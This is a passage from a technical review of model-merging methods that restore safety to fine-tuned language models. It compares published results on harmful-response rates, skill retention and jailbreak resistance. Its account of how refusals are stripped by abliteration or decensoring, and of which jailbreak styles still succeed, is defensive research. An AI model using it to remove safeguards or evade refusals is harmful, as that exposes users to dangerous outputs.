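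Rates from these two papers are not comparable. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 1.5% for the same Llama-2 chat model on 200 prompts sampled from the same source, also with GPT-4 as the judge. The model was unmodified in both papers, so the thirteenfold difference must come from the set-up.

### How the early methods held up

Both 2024 methods are now mostly of historical interest. They used Llama-2-era models, and RESTA did much worse in later tests on newer ones. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied RESTA and its own method to five public specialist models.

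EnchTable also makes a safety vector Δ by training an aligned model on harmful data, but it trains a linearised version of the model, following Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that linearised training gives vectors that interfere less. It then adds the vector layer by layer:

θ_merged = θ_specialist + α e^(−s) Δ, with α = β ‖τ‖ / ‖Δ‖

The factor α scales the safety vector to a fixed fraction β of the task vector's length, one tenth by default. The score s measures how much the main directions of the two vectors overlap in a layer, and layers with more overlap get less of the correction. The developer makes Δ once for each model family and can reuse it on any specialist in that family without the specialist's training data.

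The next table gives average harmful response rates over four sets of harmful questions, and average task scores. The Llama rows use a version of EnchTable that changes only feed-forward weights in the middle layers, and the last two rows use a version that changes only attention weights.

| Specialist | Harmful, alone | Harmful, RESTA | Harmful, EnchTable | Task, alone | Task, RESTA | Task, EnchTable |
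|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, programming | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3, medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, programming | 32.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 68.3% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Mistral, programming | 64.8% | 64.5% | 15.0% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 43.6% |

RESTA still restored most of the safety in three of the five models, but it lowered the Llama mathematics specialist's skill by 15 points. It made the medical specialist less skilled and less safe. RESTA assumes that the safety vector cancels harm, so at worst the vector should do nothing. That assumption cannot explain the medical result, but an interaction between the two vectors could.

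On Mistral, RESTA did not change the task scores and barely changed the harmful response rate. The same happened with a Llama model fine-tuned by LoRA, although RESTA had worked on LoRA fine-tunes in the original paper. The added vector was probably too short to affect these models, so the two failures are better evidence about the choice of γ than about the method.

Wu and colleagues' experiments also support this. When they added their linearised vector to the Llama programming model without scaling, the harmful response rate stayed at about 80% and the skill did not change. With scaling, the rate fell to 2.9% in the attention version. An ordinary vector with the same scaling gave a rate of 63.7% and reduced skill by ten points, which the team takes as evidence that linearised training is essential. But RESTA brought the same model's rate down to 2.0% with an ordinary vector. Good results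 are evidently possible without linearised training, though it may well make the method more dependable.

As β, the coefficient on the safety vector, increased, the programming model's harmful response rate fell until β reached about 0.12 and then rose again, while its skill declined throughout. A developer who raises β to reduce harmful answers may therefore get more of them.

EnchTable's results are the best of any method here that starts from a finished specialist. Its Llama mathematics and medical models kept nearly all of the specialists' scores and were safer than the Llama 3 chat model, which gave harmful answers 3.0% of the time. However, a model that is safer than its aligned parent may be refusing too much, and none of the paper's eleven evaluation datasets tests for over-refusal. Because the models kept their skill scores, they can't be refusing everything, but they could still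 refuse legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as a pharmacist's question about overdoses.

The paper also tests ten kinds of jailbreak. When harmful requests used slang, misspellings or role play, the EnchTable models answered fewer than 10% of them, while the chat model answered 30% to 60%. Persuasive requests worked better. When requests misrepresented their purpose, the EnchTable models for programming and mathematics still gave harmful answers 25% to 45% of the time, compared with about 60% for the chat model and over 80% for the specialists alone. Only one of the ten jailbreaks, DRA, works over several rounds, which makes it the closest to an adaptive test. The EnchTable models almost never gave harmful answers to it, but the chat model rarely did either, so it was not a demanding test.

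### Adding a specialist and an aligned parent to their common base

When the specialist comes from the raw base model, the aligned parent has a task vector of its own. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, simply add both vectors in full:

θ_merged = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_aligned

This method, called MergeAlign, was tested on Llama-3-8B with a medical specialist, a finance specialist, and Meta's own chat model as the aligned parent. Task scores are averages over five tests in each field. The safety figures come from 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

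| Field | Task score: aligned, specialist, merge | Harmful response rate: aligned, specialist, merge | Skill kept | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 58.1%, 61.4%, 61.3% | 1.2%, 70.3%, 1.7% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Finance | 70.8%, 74.5%, 74.1% | 1.2%, 47.1%, 2.1% | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The medical merge gave harmful answers to 11 prompts and its aligned parent to 8, which is nearly the same. This counts as full separation under the 5% standard.

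The medical average, however, depends heavily on one test. On MQP, a test of whether two medical questions mean the same thing, the merge scored 83.9%, above the specialist's 79.3%. Without MQP, the merge kept only 58% of the specialist's advantage over the chat model. In finance, the merge kept 46% of the advantage on ConvFinQA, a test of numerical questions about company reports, where the parents differed most. In the averages, scores above the specialist's on some tests offset losses on others, so a hospital that needed one particular ability would have to test for it.

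Thakkar and colleagues also compared MergeAlign with preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. They trained the medical specialist in several ways and scored safety on a second set of prompts, from BeaverTails.

| Method | Medical score | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| DPO, LoRA | 59.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO, LoRA | 59.8% | 18.5% |
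| ORPO, LoRA, better safety data | 60.3% | 13.9% |
| ORPO, all weights | 58.6% | 10.5% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 0.3% |

Merging easily outperformed preference training, but the main preference-training runs used 7,000 public examples, while the merge drew on Meta's far larger safety effort. The comparison therefore doesn't show that merging beats equally thorough training. It still matters to a small developer, who can download Meta's chat model but can't repeat its training.

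With models from the Qwen 2.5 family, MergeAlign made a programming specialist safer with little loss of skill, but it made a mathematics specialist both worse at mathematics and less safe. Randomly dropping half of the changes before merging did not solve the problem. The team suspects that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. That can't be a general rule, since Farn's, Bhardwaj's and Wu's teams all kept the reasoning or mathematical skill in at least some merges. The distance between the parent models may also be a cause, because the guarantee for averaged models weakens as that distance grows.

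### A worked trade-off curve

Thakkar and colleagues merged the two medical parents by SLERP, with the aligned parent weighted at 0.3 and at 0.7. These two merges and their parents give four points on a rough trade-off curve, all measured on the same 659 prompts. The last row adds the full MergeAlign result.

| Aligned parent's weight | Medical score | Harmful response rate | Skill kept | Safety recovered |
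|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (specialist) | 61.4% | 70.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 62.1% | 20.6% | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 61.7% | 11.5% | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| 1 (aligned parent) | 58.1% | 1.2% | 0 | 1 |
| Both vectors in full | 61.3% | 1.7% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As the aligned parent's weight increases, each point of safety gained comes with a much larger loss of skill. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 reduces harmful answers by 50 points, and the medical score rises by 0.8 points. Going from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces harmful answers by another 9 points and lowers the medical score by 0.5, or about 0.05 for each point of safety. Going from 0.7 to the aligned parent itself reduces harmful answers by 10 more points and lowers the medical score by 3.6, or 0.35 for each point of safety, nearly seven times the loss per point in the previous step.

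Neither of the two merges on the curve is both as safe as the aligned parent and as good at medicine as the specialist. With a weight of 0.7 on the aligned parent, the merged model matches the specialist at medicine but gives harmful answers about nine times as often as the aligned parent. If the curve were straight between 0.7 and 1, recovering 95% of the safety would require a weight of about 0.9 and keep only 37% of the skill gain. The real curve may well lie above that line, and tests at 0.8 and 0.9 would show whether it does.

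MergeAlign does match both parents, at least on average, but its merge lies off the curve. On the curve, more of one parent means less of the other, whereas MergeAlign adds both task vectors at full strength. Its success suggests that safety fell at 0.7 mostly because the aligned parent was diluted, not because the medical skill required losing it. The team also found that reducing either coefficient below 1 made the results worse. This option is therefore open to a developer with two separate task vectors, but not to someone averaging a specialist with its own parent.

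### Merging in a production model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model for business customers, describes merging as central to the model's training. Cohere trained a general instruction-following model, then fine-tuned six specialists from it for programming, safety, mathematics, many languages, long documents, and answering from retrieved documents. It merged the six into one model, trained six new specialists from that model by reinforcement learning and preference training, and merged those too.

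Both merges are plain weighted averages, with weights summing to 1. Cohere tried SLERP and task vectors and found no significant improvement. It chose the weights by trial and error, guided by about 500 separate measurements, and reports that testing took far more resources than merging. Giving a specialist model more weight usually improved performance in its area, but the damage to other areas was much harder to predict.

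Cohere made merges that each left out one specialist to find out which ones were causing damage. Some specialists did make others worse, and small differences in style or answer format could be enough to cause this. Cohere's remedy was to add a little data from the other areas to each specialist's training, which someone merging finished models from the internet cannot do. It concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than the best possible score for any of them. This agrees with Gilestro's experiments, where merges broke when the parents had learned contradictory answers.

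Cohere also used the simple form of the backcross, averaging a specialist with the model it came from. Training specialists on short texts had made them worse at long ones, and averaging recovered much of the lost ability while keeping the new skill.

After the second merge, Cohere trained the model further with fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, a stage it calls polishing. Polishing was meant partly to repair faults that merging had introduced, and it did more than any other stage to make the model's answers both safe and helpful.

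## Does merging only selected layers or weights do better?

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the aligned model it came from reduces every change that fine-tuning made, including those the task skill needs. Selective merging tries to undo only the changes that harm safety. The developer uses a measurement of the weights to find those changes, then merges only the layers or weights where they occur. For this to work, the measurement has to predict which changes harm safety.

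A selective merge can do well even if the measurement used to choose its layers or weights predicts nothing, because resetting any part of the specialist's task vector shrinks it, and a smaller task vector often means a safer model. Farn's team averaged a medical Llama specialist with its parent, which only scales the task vector, and recovered 92% of the lost safety on one test without losing any skill.

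Two controls can show whether selecting layers makes the model safer at the same level of skill. One scales the whole task vector until the model is as skilled as the selective merge, then compares the safety of the two models. The other resets the same number of randomly chosen layers and repeats this many times. If selection made no difference, the selected layers would have a 1 in 21 chance of giving a safer model than all of 20 random picks with the same skill.

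### Selecting layers by the direction of their changes

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a method that needs no data and no further training. It works on a chat model that someone has fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, and handles each layer separately:

1. Subtract the raw base model's weights from the chat model's: V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Build the matrix C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.
3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by C, and compute the cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW.
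4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

The reasoning is that V contains the directions of alignment training, so an update that points elsewhere is suspect. Hsu and colleagues tested this on chat models they had fine-tuned to summarise dialogues, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. The summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary. Cells with three figures give the scores for the original chat model, the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuned model with Safe LoRA applied, in that order.

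| Model | Summary score | Harmful response rate | Skill kept | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0%, 50.7%, 49.8% | 3.0%, 45.5%, 8.8% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7%, 49.4%, 49.0% | 6.4%, 20.6%, 10.3% | 0.98 | 0.72 |

This took only seven layers in Llama 2, about 11% of those with an adapter, and about 35% in Llama 3. The harmful response rates come from keyword matching.

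Applying C in step 4 is closer to deletion, although Hsu and colleagues call it a projection. A true projection multiplies each direction by 1 or 0, whereas C multiplies the i-th main direction of V by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the size of V along that direction. The multiplier averages ‖V‖/d over all d directions. In Llama-2 7B, d is 4,096, and ‖V‖, the size of the difference between a base matrix and a chat matrix, is almost certainly far smaller than that, so most updates shrink to nearly nothing.

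In one of the paper's experiments, applying C seems to have deleted the effects of fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples alone and applied C to every layer. The resulting model and the chat model before fine-tuning both had a harmful response rate of 3.03%, and they scored 6.34 and 6.31 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

The paper also tries a true projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square and has full rank, this formula gives the identity matrix and should change nothing. Yet it cut the average harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18 on a 1-to-5 scale. Either V did not have full rank or rounding errors in the inverse partly caused the drop.

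### Replacing the suspect layers with safer ones

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep the cosine test but treat the failing layers differently. They first train a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers, using between 100 and 2,500 examples. Where the skill adapter fails the test, they merge the two:

ΔW_merged = α ΔW_skill + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

Layers that pass the threshold keep the skill adapter unchanged. The best thresholds were around 0.7, with α between about 0.7 and 0.8, so the safe adapter has a weight of about 0.2 to 0.3 in each merged layer. The developer trains the safe adapter once per model and can reuse it for any skill.

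The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K. DirectHarm and HexPhi are sets of plain harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The last two columns use GSM8K and DirectHarm.

| Model | GSM8K | DirectHarm | HexPhi | Skill kept | Safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 22.67% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist | 27.37% | 27.8% | 16.4% | 1 | 0 |
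| Safety data mixed into training | 26.00% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| RESTA (adds a safety vector) | 24.94% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Safe LoRA | 26.15% | 10.2% | 6.9% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| SafeMERGE | 26.96% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

SafeMERGE has the best combination of safety and skill, though it solved only 11 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems than Safe LoRA. The methods differ more on PubMedQA, a biomedical test on which the specialist scored 72.6% and the chat model 55.2%. SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the specialist's gain (72.2%), while RESTA lost most of it (57.1%). But RESTA was safer, scoring 5.8% on DirectHarm compared with SafeMERGE's 8.1%.

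SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA differ in more than selection, because SafeMERGE also adds new safety training. On Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, its merges gave fewer harmful answers than the chat models themselves, for both skills. Repairing the damage from fine-tuning would only restore the chat model's level of safety. The safe adapter accounts for the further improvement, since on its own it lowered Llama 3.1's DirectHarm rate from 11.3% to between 6.3% and 8.9%, depending on the amount of data. Djuhera and colleagues did not test over-refusal or jailbreaks, so some of the extra safety may be excessive caution.

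Such an adapter may reduce task skill only slightly, whichever layers the developer applies it to. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that training a LoRA adapter on refusals alone made models refuse more jailbreaks while preserving general ability. The paper attributes this to a low-rank safety update that is largely orthogonal to the original model's transformations. Orthogonality is weak evidence because even unrelated updates tend to be nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions. The preserved scores matter more here, and they suggest that SafeMERGE could work fairly well even with a poor choice of layers.

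The cosine test also cannot distinguish strengthening alignment from undoing it. The similarity has the same sign as

⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ = ‖VᵀΔW‖² / ‖V‖

which is never negative. Reversing ΔW changes nothing, because the minus sign disappears in the square. An update equal to V, which repeats alignment training, gets exactly the same score as −V, which removes it. Djuhera and colleagues describe failing layers as orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but the test can only detect the orthogonal ones.

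### Selecting individual weights

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, learn the selection from data. They multiply each entry of the specialist's task vector by the corresponding entry of a mask, then add the result to the aligned parent. The merged model has the parent's weight where the mask is 0 and the specialist's where it is 1. Training adjusts only the mask, using pairs of safe and unsafe answers, until the merged model is more likely to give the safe ones. This training uses no skill data, so the skill survives only if its weight changes don't interfere with safe answers.

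The team gave an uncensored 7-billion-parameter WizardLM model safety training, then fine-tuned separate copies for programming, mathematics and each of three languages. GPT-3.5 compared each model's answers to harmful questions with those of the original uncensored model. Higher scores mean safer answers. The scores appear to be wins minus losses, since some are negative. The safety columns show averages across all five fine-tuned models.

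| Model | Safety, CatQA | Safety, BeaverTails | HumanEval, programming specialist | GSM8K, mathematics specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 76.2 | 52.8 | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| Specialists | 37.2 | 8.4 | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| DARE | 39.8 | 9.6 | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| RESTA | 52.1 | 9.1 | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Learned mask | 77.1 | 33.7 | 11.7% | 10.5% |

The mask returned the models to their parent's level on CatQA and closed 57% of the gap on BeaverTails. Their GSM8K scores are weak evidence of whether the mask preserves mathematical skill, because fine-tuning had added less than two points. In a second experiment with TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised GSM8K from 1.3% to 15.1%. The masked model scored 15.2%, while the RESTA model scored 2.9%. On BeaverTails, the mask recovered only 41% of the mathematics specialist's lost safety.

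A mask with one adjustable number per weight is very flexible, and the method is a form of safety training that can only switch changes off. The masked TinyLlama mathematics model was safer on CatQA than its aligned parent (41.3 against 33.8), so it must have gained some safety from the new preference data.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, select weights for several parents at once, starting from their common raw base. The name stands for location, election and disjoint merging. To locate important weights, the method runs examples of each task through the model and scores every weight θ as

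importance = average of |θ × gradient of the loss|

For each task, the method ranks the weights in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The election step keeps the weights that rank highly in both. The disjoint step drops any weight selected for two or more tasks, so that no two task vectors change the same weight. The merge then scales what is left of each task vector by its own coefficient and adds it to the base model.

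The paper's main table covers Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model, MAmmoTH2 for mathematics and Replete-Coder for programming. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often a model responds harmfully, MATH contains harder competition problems, and MBPP and HumanEvalPack test programming. Model Stock averages models layer by layer without regard to safety. Two other methods in the comparison, TIES and Breadcrumbs, produced less safe models than LED-Merging in every combination.

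| Model or merge | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | HumanEvalPack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.5% | 18.7% | 81.1% | 24.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.0% | 50.6% | 79.0% | 36.7% | – | – |
| Programming specialist | 61.3% | 90.4% | – | – | 33.6% | 42.7% |
| Chat + mathematics, task arithmetic | 26.5% | 28.9% | 54.6% | 16.8% | – | – |
| Chat + mathematics, Model Stock | 36.0% | 39.6% | 59.7% | 16.6% | – | – |
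| Chat + mathematics, LED | 21.0% | 11.3% | 49.9% | 16.1% | – | – |
| Chat + programming, task arithmetic | 38.0% | 31.1% | – | – | 37.8% | 18.9% |
| Chat + programming, Model Stock | 17.3% | 12.7% | – | – | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| Chat + programming, LED | 14.8% | 10.2% | – | – | 47.2% | 37.8% |
| All three, task arithmetic | 32.0% | 38.4% | 13.1% | 9.9% | 21.8% | 9.2% |
| All three, Model Stock | 23.3% | 17.8% | 52.9% | 15.2% | 47.8% | 36.6% |
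| All three, LED | 20.8% | 10.4% | 52.4% | 15.1% | 44.6% | 36.6% |

LED-Merging produced the safest models throughout, but its merges with the mathematics specialist did badly at mathematics. The chat model alone solves more GSM8K problems than the specialist, and the merge of the two scored about 30 points below either on GSM8K and below both on MATH. Ma and colleagues describe the three-way merge as preserving 66.3% of the specialist's mathematical ability, but the unmerged chat model reaches 103% by the same measure. Every method did badly with this pair, so the two models may be hard to merge.

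Results were much better for programming. On HumanEvalPack and HarmBench, LED-Merging kept 87% of the skill gain and recovered all of the lost safety. But Model Stock, which merges models without identifying safety-related weights, kept 91% of the gain and also recovered all of the lost safety. The two methods still differ by 2.5 points on HarmBench.

Ma and colleagues' LED merge looks most impressive on Mistral, but there it kept less than 1% of the mathematics specialist's skill gain. It answered 16.0% of HarmBench's requests, compared with 54.8% for the chat model and 46.0% for the specialist. Its GSM8K score was 50.34%, compared with 50.19% for the chat model and 75.36% for the specialist. The merge can't have inherited its safety from its parents, because both were much less safe. Ma and colleagues point out that some rival merges looked safe only because they no longer followed instructions.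 Measuring over-refusal might show whether something similar happened to their own merge, but they did not do this.

### Removing a refusal direction

SubSafe-Merge, the method in *When Skills Meet Safety*, looks for safety in a narrower difference between models. It subtracts an abliterated copy from the chat model. In each layer, it takes the main directions of that difference, up to eight of them, as the safety subspace. It then removes the part of the incoming task vector that lies in this subspace:

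θ_merged = θ_aligned + λ P⊥ τ

where P⊥ is the projection onto everything outside the subspace. Safe LoRA does the reverse and keeps only the part inside its own subspace. Both can reduce harm, since both remove part of the update.

The researchers merged an uncensored model into three chat models at λ = 0.6. Each cell lists results for the chat model, the ordinary merge and SubSafe-Merge, but the GSM8K cells list only the two merges. The adaptive test is GCG.

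| Model | Harmful, static | Harmful, adaptive | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20%, 46%, 18% | 48%, 54%, 36% | 80%, 80% |
| Llama | 17%, 31%, 18% | 22%, 34%, 16% | 69%, 71% |
| Mistral | 48%, 59%, 48% | 50%, 68%, 66% | 49%, 49% |

On fixed prompts, SubSafe-Merge undid the whole effect of the merge. The adaptive results are less reliable because each rests on 50 prompts and a second adaptive test on Qwen found no benefit. In that test, attacks succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary merge and 76% against both SubSafe-Merge and the chat model. Mistral remained easy to break, and the paper acknowledges that the method can remove what a merge added but cannot repair a weak starting model.

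Its other stated limit is harm that lies outside the subspace. The projection did not help Qwen's merge with the Alpaca fine-tune, which had a harmful response rate of 28% without it and 29% with it. Only 3.4% of that task vector's energy was in the subspace. Harm from deliberate decensoring can also lie outside it. One public model had lost its refusals through ordinary further training rather than abliteration, and only 0.1% of its task vector lay in the subspace. Merging it raised the harmful response rate to 47%, and the projection lowered that by only two points.

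Vectors for real skills, from mathematics to law, also had only about 0.1% of their energy in the subspace, so the projection should barely affect them. Chance would produce much the same figure, since eight random directions in a layer with 3,584 output dimensions would hold about 0.2% of any update. The paper nevertheless treats the low figure as a geometric signature of real skills.

### Does selection beat shrinking or chance?

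None of the five papers reports both controls at equal skill:

| Method | Scaling down the whole task vector | Choosing layers or weights at random |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Not in the main experiments | Not in the main experiments |
| Yi and colleagues' mask | No | Random dropping, with the rest scaled up |
| SafeMERGE | Merges every layer, but not at equal skill | No, but tries another selection rule |
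| LED-Merging | No | Random weights, with no safety scores |
| SubSafe-Merge | Yes, with a donor that adds no skill | No |

*When Skills Meet Safety* comes closest to comparing selective merging with scaling down the whole vector. A Qwen model merged with SubSafe-Merge gave harmful answers to 18% of requests, compared with 26% for an ordinary merge scaled down to λ = 0.2. Both scored 80% on GSM8K. The paper concludes that removing the harmful subspace works better than scaling down the whole vector.

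The uncensored donor makes this result easy to achieve. About 99.3% of its task vector's energy lies in the subspace, so the projection leaves only 0.7% of the energy, or about 8% of the vector's length. SubSafe-Merge at λ = 0.6 is therefore about as far from the chat model as an ordinary merge at λ = 0.05. The fair comparison is with an ordinary merge near that λ, or even with the chat model itself (λ = 0), which scores 20% and 80%. Scaling the task vector down further would have done as well as SubSafe-Merge. A proper test needs a donor that has a useful skill as well as missing refusals.

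The same paper finds that SubSafe-Merge matches a version of SafeMERGE that resets whole layers, both on skill and on fixed prompts. That version reset 57 of Qwen's 339 weight arrays at all three thresholds tested. Abliteration typically also edits 57 arrays, two in each of the model's 28 layers plus the table of word embeddings. If these are the same 57 arrays, the method removed the donor's entire contribution.

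Djuhera and colleagues varied the threshold in SafeMERGE, which gives a partial control. As more layers failed the test and were merged with the safe adapter, the model became safer and less skilled. At a threshold of 1, every layer was merged. Merging only eight layers already made a large difference. But α stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether merging selected layers is better than merging every layer with less of the safe adapter in each. Testing that would require comparing the two at equal skill. SafeMERGE is also not very selective at its best settings, where it merges 28 of 64 adapter layers in Llama 2 and 34 of 56 in Qwen.

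The paper does compare SafeMERGE with Farn's method of averaging with the chat model, which should be the same as scaling. But the formula printed in the paper adds half of the chat model's weights to the specialist's full weights, which is not an average, so it is unclear how closely this comparison resembles the scaling control.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. On Llama 3.1, the distance rule gave 42.1% on GSM8K and a harmful response rate of 17.4%, compared with 78.5% and 8.8% for the cosine rule. The gap is so large that something else may be wrong, especially since 42.1% is far below both the chat model's 73.8% and the specialist's 78.2%. Perhaps some combinations of merged and unmerged layers break the model, or the distance rule had poor settings. Merging randomly selected layers for comparison would have shown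 which explanation was right.

The best evidence for selection comes from Yi and colleagues' comparison of the learned mask with DARE, which drops changes at random. The two methods had similar task scores, but DARE averaged 39.8 on CatQA, while the learned mask averaged 77.1. Choosing weights with the help of safety data therefore works better than choosing them at random. However, DARE also scales up the changes it keeps, so the comparison still doesn't control for shrinkage. A random mask with the same share of zeros and no rescaling would test both selection and shrinkage.

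In LED-Merging's random control on Mistral, GSM8K fell to 25.6% and the model stopped following instructions properly, so Ma and colleagues did not score its safety. This shows only that careless selection can ruin a merge. The test that left out the disjoint step is more informative. That merge scored 72.9% on GSM8K and answered 63.0% of harmful requests, while the full method scored 50.3% and answered 16.0%. The disjoint step therefore made the merge safer but removed almost all of the skill gain. Shrinking the mathematics vector to zero would leave the chat model, which has the same GSM8K score as the full method but answers 54.8% of harmful requests. LED-Merging did beat shrinking here, but its model was safer than both parents and no better at mathematics than the chat model, which isn't the separation a developer wants.

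### Why selection can help without a distinct safety subspace

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE both derive their directions from the difference between a chat model and its base model. Ponkshe and colleagues compared this difference with random projections and found that its main directions encode skill as well as safety. They concluded that restricting updates to those directions controls how much a model's behaviour changes, not whether the change is safe. Safe LoRA's results are compatible with this, since its matrix C mostly shrinks the layers it is applied to.

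The other methods use information that Ponkshe's filter lacked. SafeMERGE uses an adapter trained on safe answers, Yi and colleagues train their mask on safety preferences, and SubSafe-Merge uses a copy of the model that differs from the original almost only in refusal behavior. Any of these can improve safety even if no region of the weights serves safety alone.

Selecting layers can also help when safety and skill don't occupy distinct subspaces, as long as some layers cause more safety loss per unit of skill gain than others. Suppose every one of a specialist's 64 adapter layers affects both traits, but eight of them cause half of the safety loss and only a tenth of the skill gain. If the effects add up, resetting those eight would keep 90% of the skill gain and recover 50% of the lost safety. Resetting eight average layers would keep 87.5% of the skill gain and recover only 12.5% of the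 lost safety.

Ponkshe's projections worked no better when applied one layer at a time. This is some evidence against the idea that merging only selected layers does better, but the team filtered directions within a layer rather than resetting the whole layer.

### What a marker for safety would have to predict

A useful marker would predict how much safety and skill would change if the developer removed one part of the task vector and left the rest in place. For a small part p, the first-order estimates are

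change in safety ≈ −g_safety · p

change in skill ≈ −g_skill · p

where g_safety and g_skill are the gradients of the two scores. The best parts to remove have a clearly negative g_safety · p and a g_skill · p near zero. The interaction terms matter as well, so the developer should take the gradients at the merged model and not at the base.

None of the five methods computes these quantities. The cosine test uses no gradients and ignores the sign of the update. LED-Merging multiplies each gradient by the weight itself, which estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero, not of undoing the change that fine-tuning made to it. It then takes absolute values, so a change that improves safety gets the same score as one that damages it. Yi and colleagues' mask comes closest, because its training follows the gradient of a safety loss with the task vector in place, but it has no corresponding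 term for skill.

A marker also has to work on models other than the one it came from. *When Skills Meet Safety* tests this directly on its six supposedly uncensored Qwen models. Overlap is the share of each model's task vector that lies inside SubSafe-Merge's safety subspace.

| Model | Overlap | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huihui, version 2 (same method as the reference copy) | 0.99 | 61% |
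| Josiefied, version 2 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Nerd Uncensored, version 1.0 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Josiefied, version 1 | 0.003 | 21% |
| Nerd Uncensored, version 1.1 | 0.002 | 42% |
| Orion | 0.001 | 63% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six models. Orion has as little overlap as a mathematics adapter, yet it is as harmful as the model with the most overlap. Overlap detects one way of removing refusals but can miss others. It does indicate how much SubSafe-Merge can repair. For the merge with the second Josiefied model, whose overlap is 0.32, the projection lowered the rate only from 62% to 42%.

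The researchers also tried to predict how much each merge would raise the adaptive harmful response rate, using overlap and other properties of the weights. When they left out one chat model at a time and predicted its results from the other two, the predictions were no better than chance. They acknowledge that testing the donor on harmful prompts is a more sensitive check, but measuring overlap requires no prompts.

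Measuring each layer's effect directly would avoid the need for a geometric proxy, but the effects are small. SafeMERGE's Llama 2 specialist had lost 22.8 points of safety on DirectHarm, an average of 0.36 points for each of its 64 adapter layers. The sampling error on 400 prompts is about 2.2 points, so resetting one layer and testing again would usually fail to detect its effect. Estimating all the layers' effects together, as genomic selection does for genetic markers, would do better.

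A developer could fit one regression to the scores of 400 merges, each with a random half of the layers reset. If the layers' effects are additive and the errors are independent, the standard error for each layer would fall to about 2 × 2.2 / √400, or 0.22 points. That is precise enough to identify layers that do several times the average harm, and the same 400 merges could be used to estimate each layer's effect on skill. Strong interactions between layers would make these estimates unreliable.

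## Is safety one trait or several?

Most merging experiments reduce safety to one number, usually the harmful response rate. That number is enough only if it tracks the other things people mean by safety, such as recognising harm, telling the truth and behaving well when nobody has asked for anything harmful. These traits may vary separately, as resistance to different diseases does in barley. Plants with a broken *Mlo* gene resist powdery mildew but are more susceptible to several other fungi, so a breeder who tested only for mildew would miss that weakness.

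### Refusing harmful prompts and grading them

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small chat model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, on different safety tasks. They trained one copy to refuse jailbreaks, using about 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak collection. They trained the other to grade medical prompts from 0 to 3 by how harmful they are, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES benchmark. They then merged the two copies in equal parts using four standard methods.

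| Model | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge by plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merge by TIES after DARE | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

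Every merge preserved refusal but not grading. Plain averaging kept 92% of the refuser's advantage at refusing but only 16% of the grader's advantage at grading.

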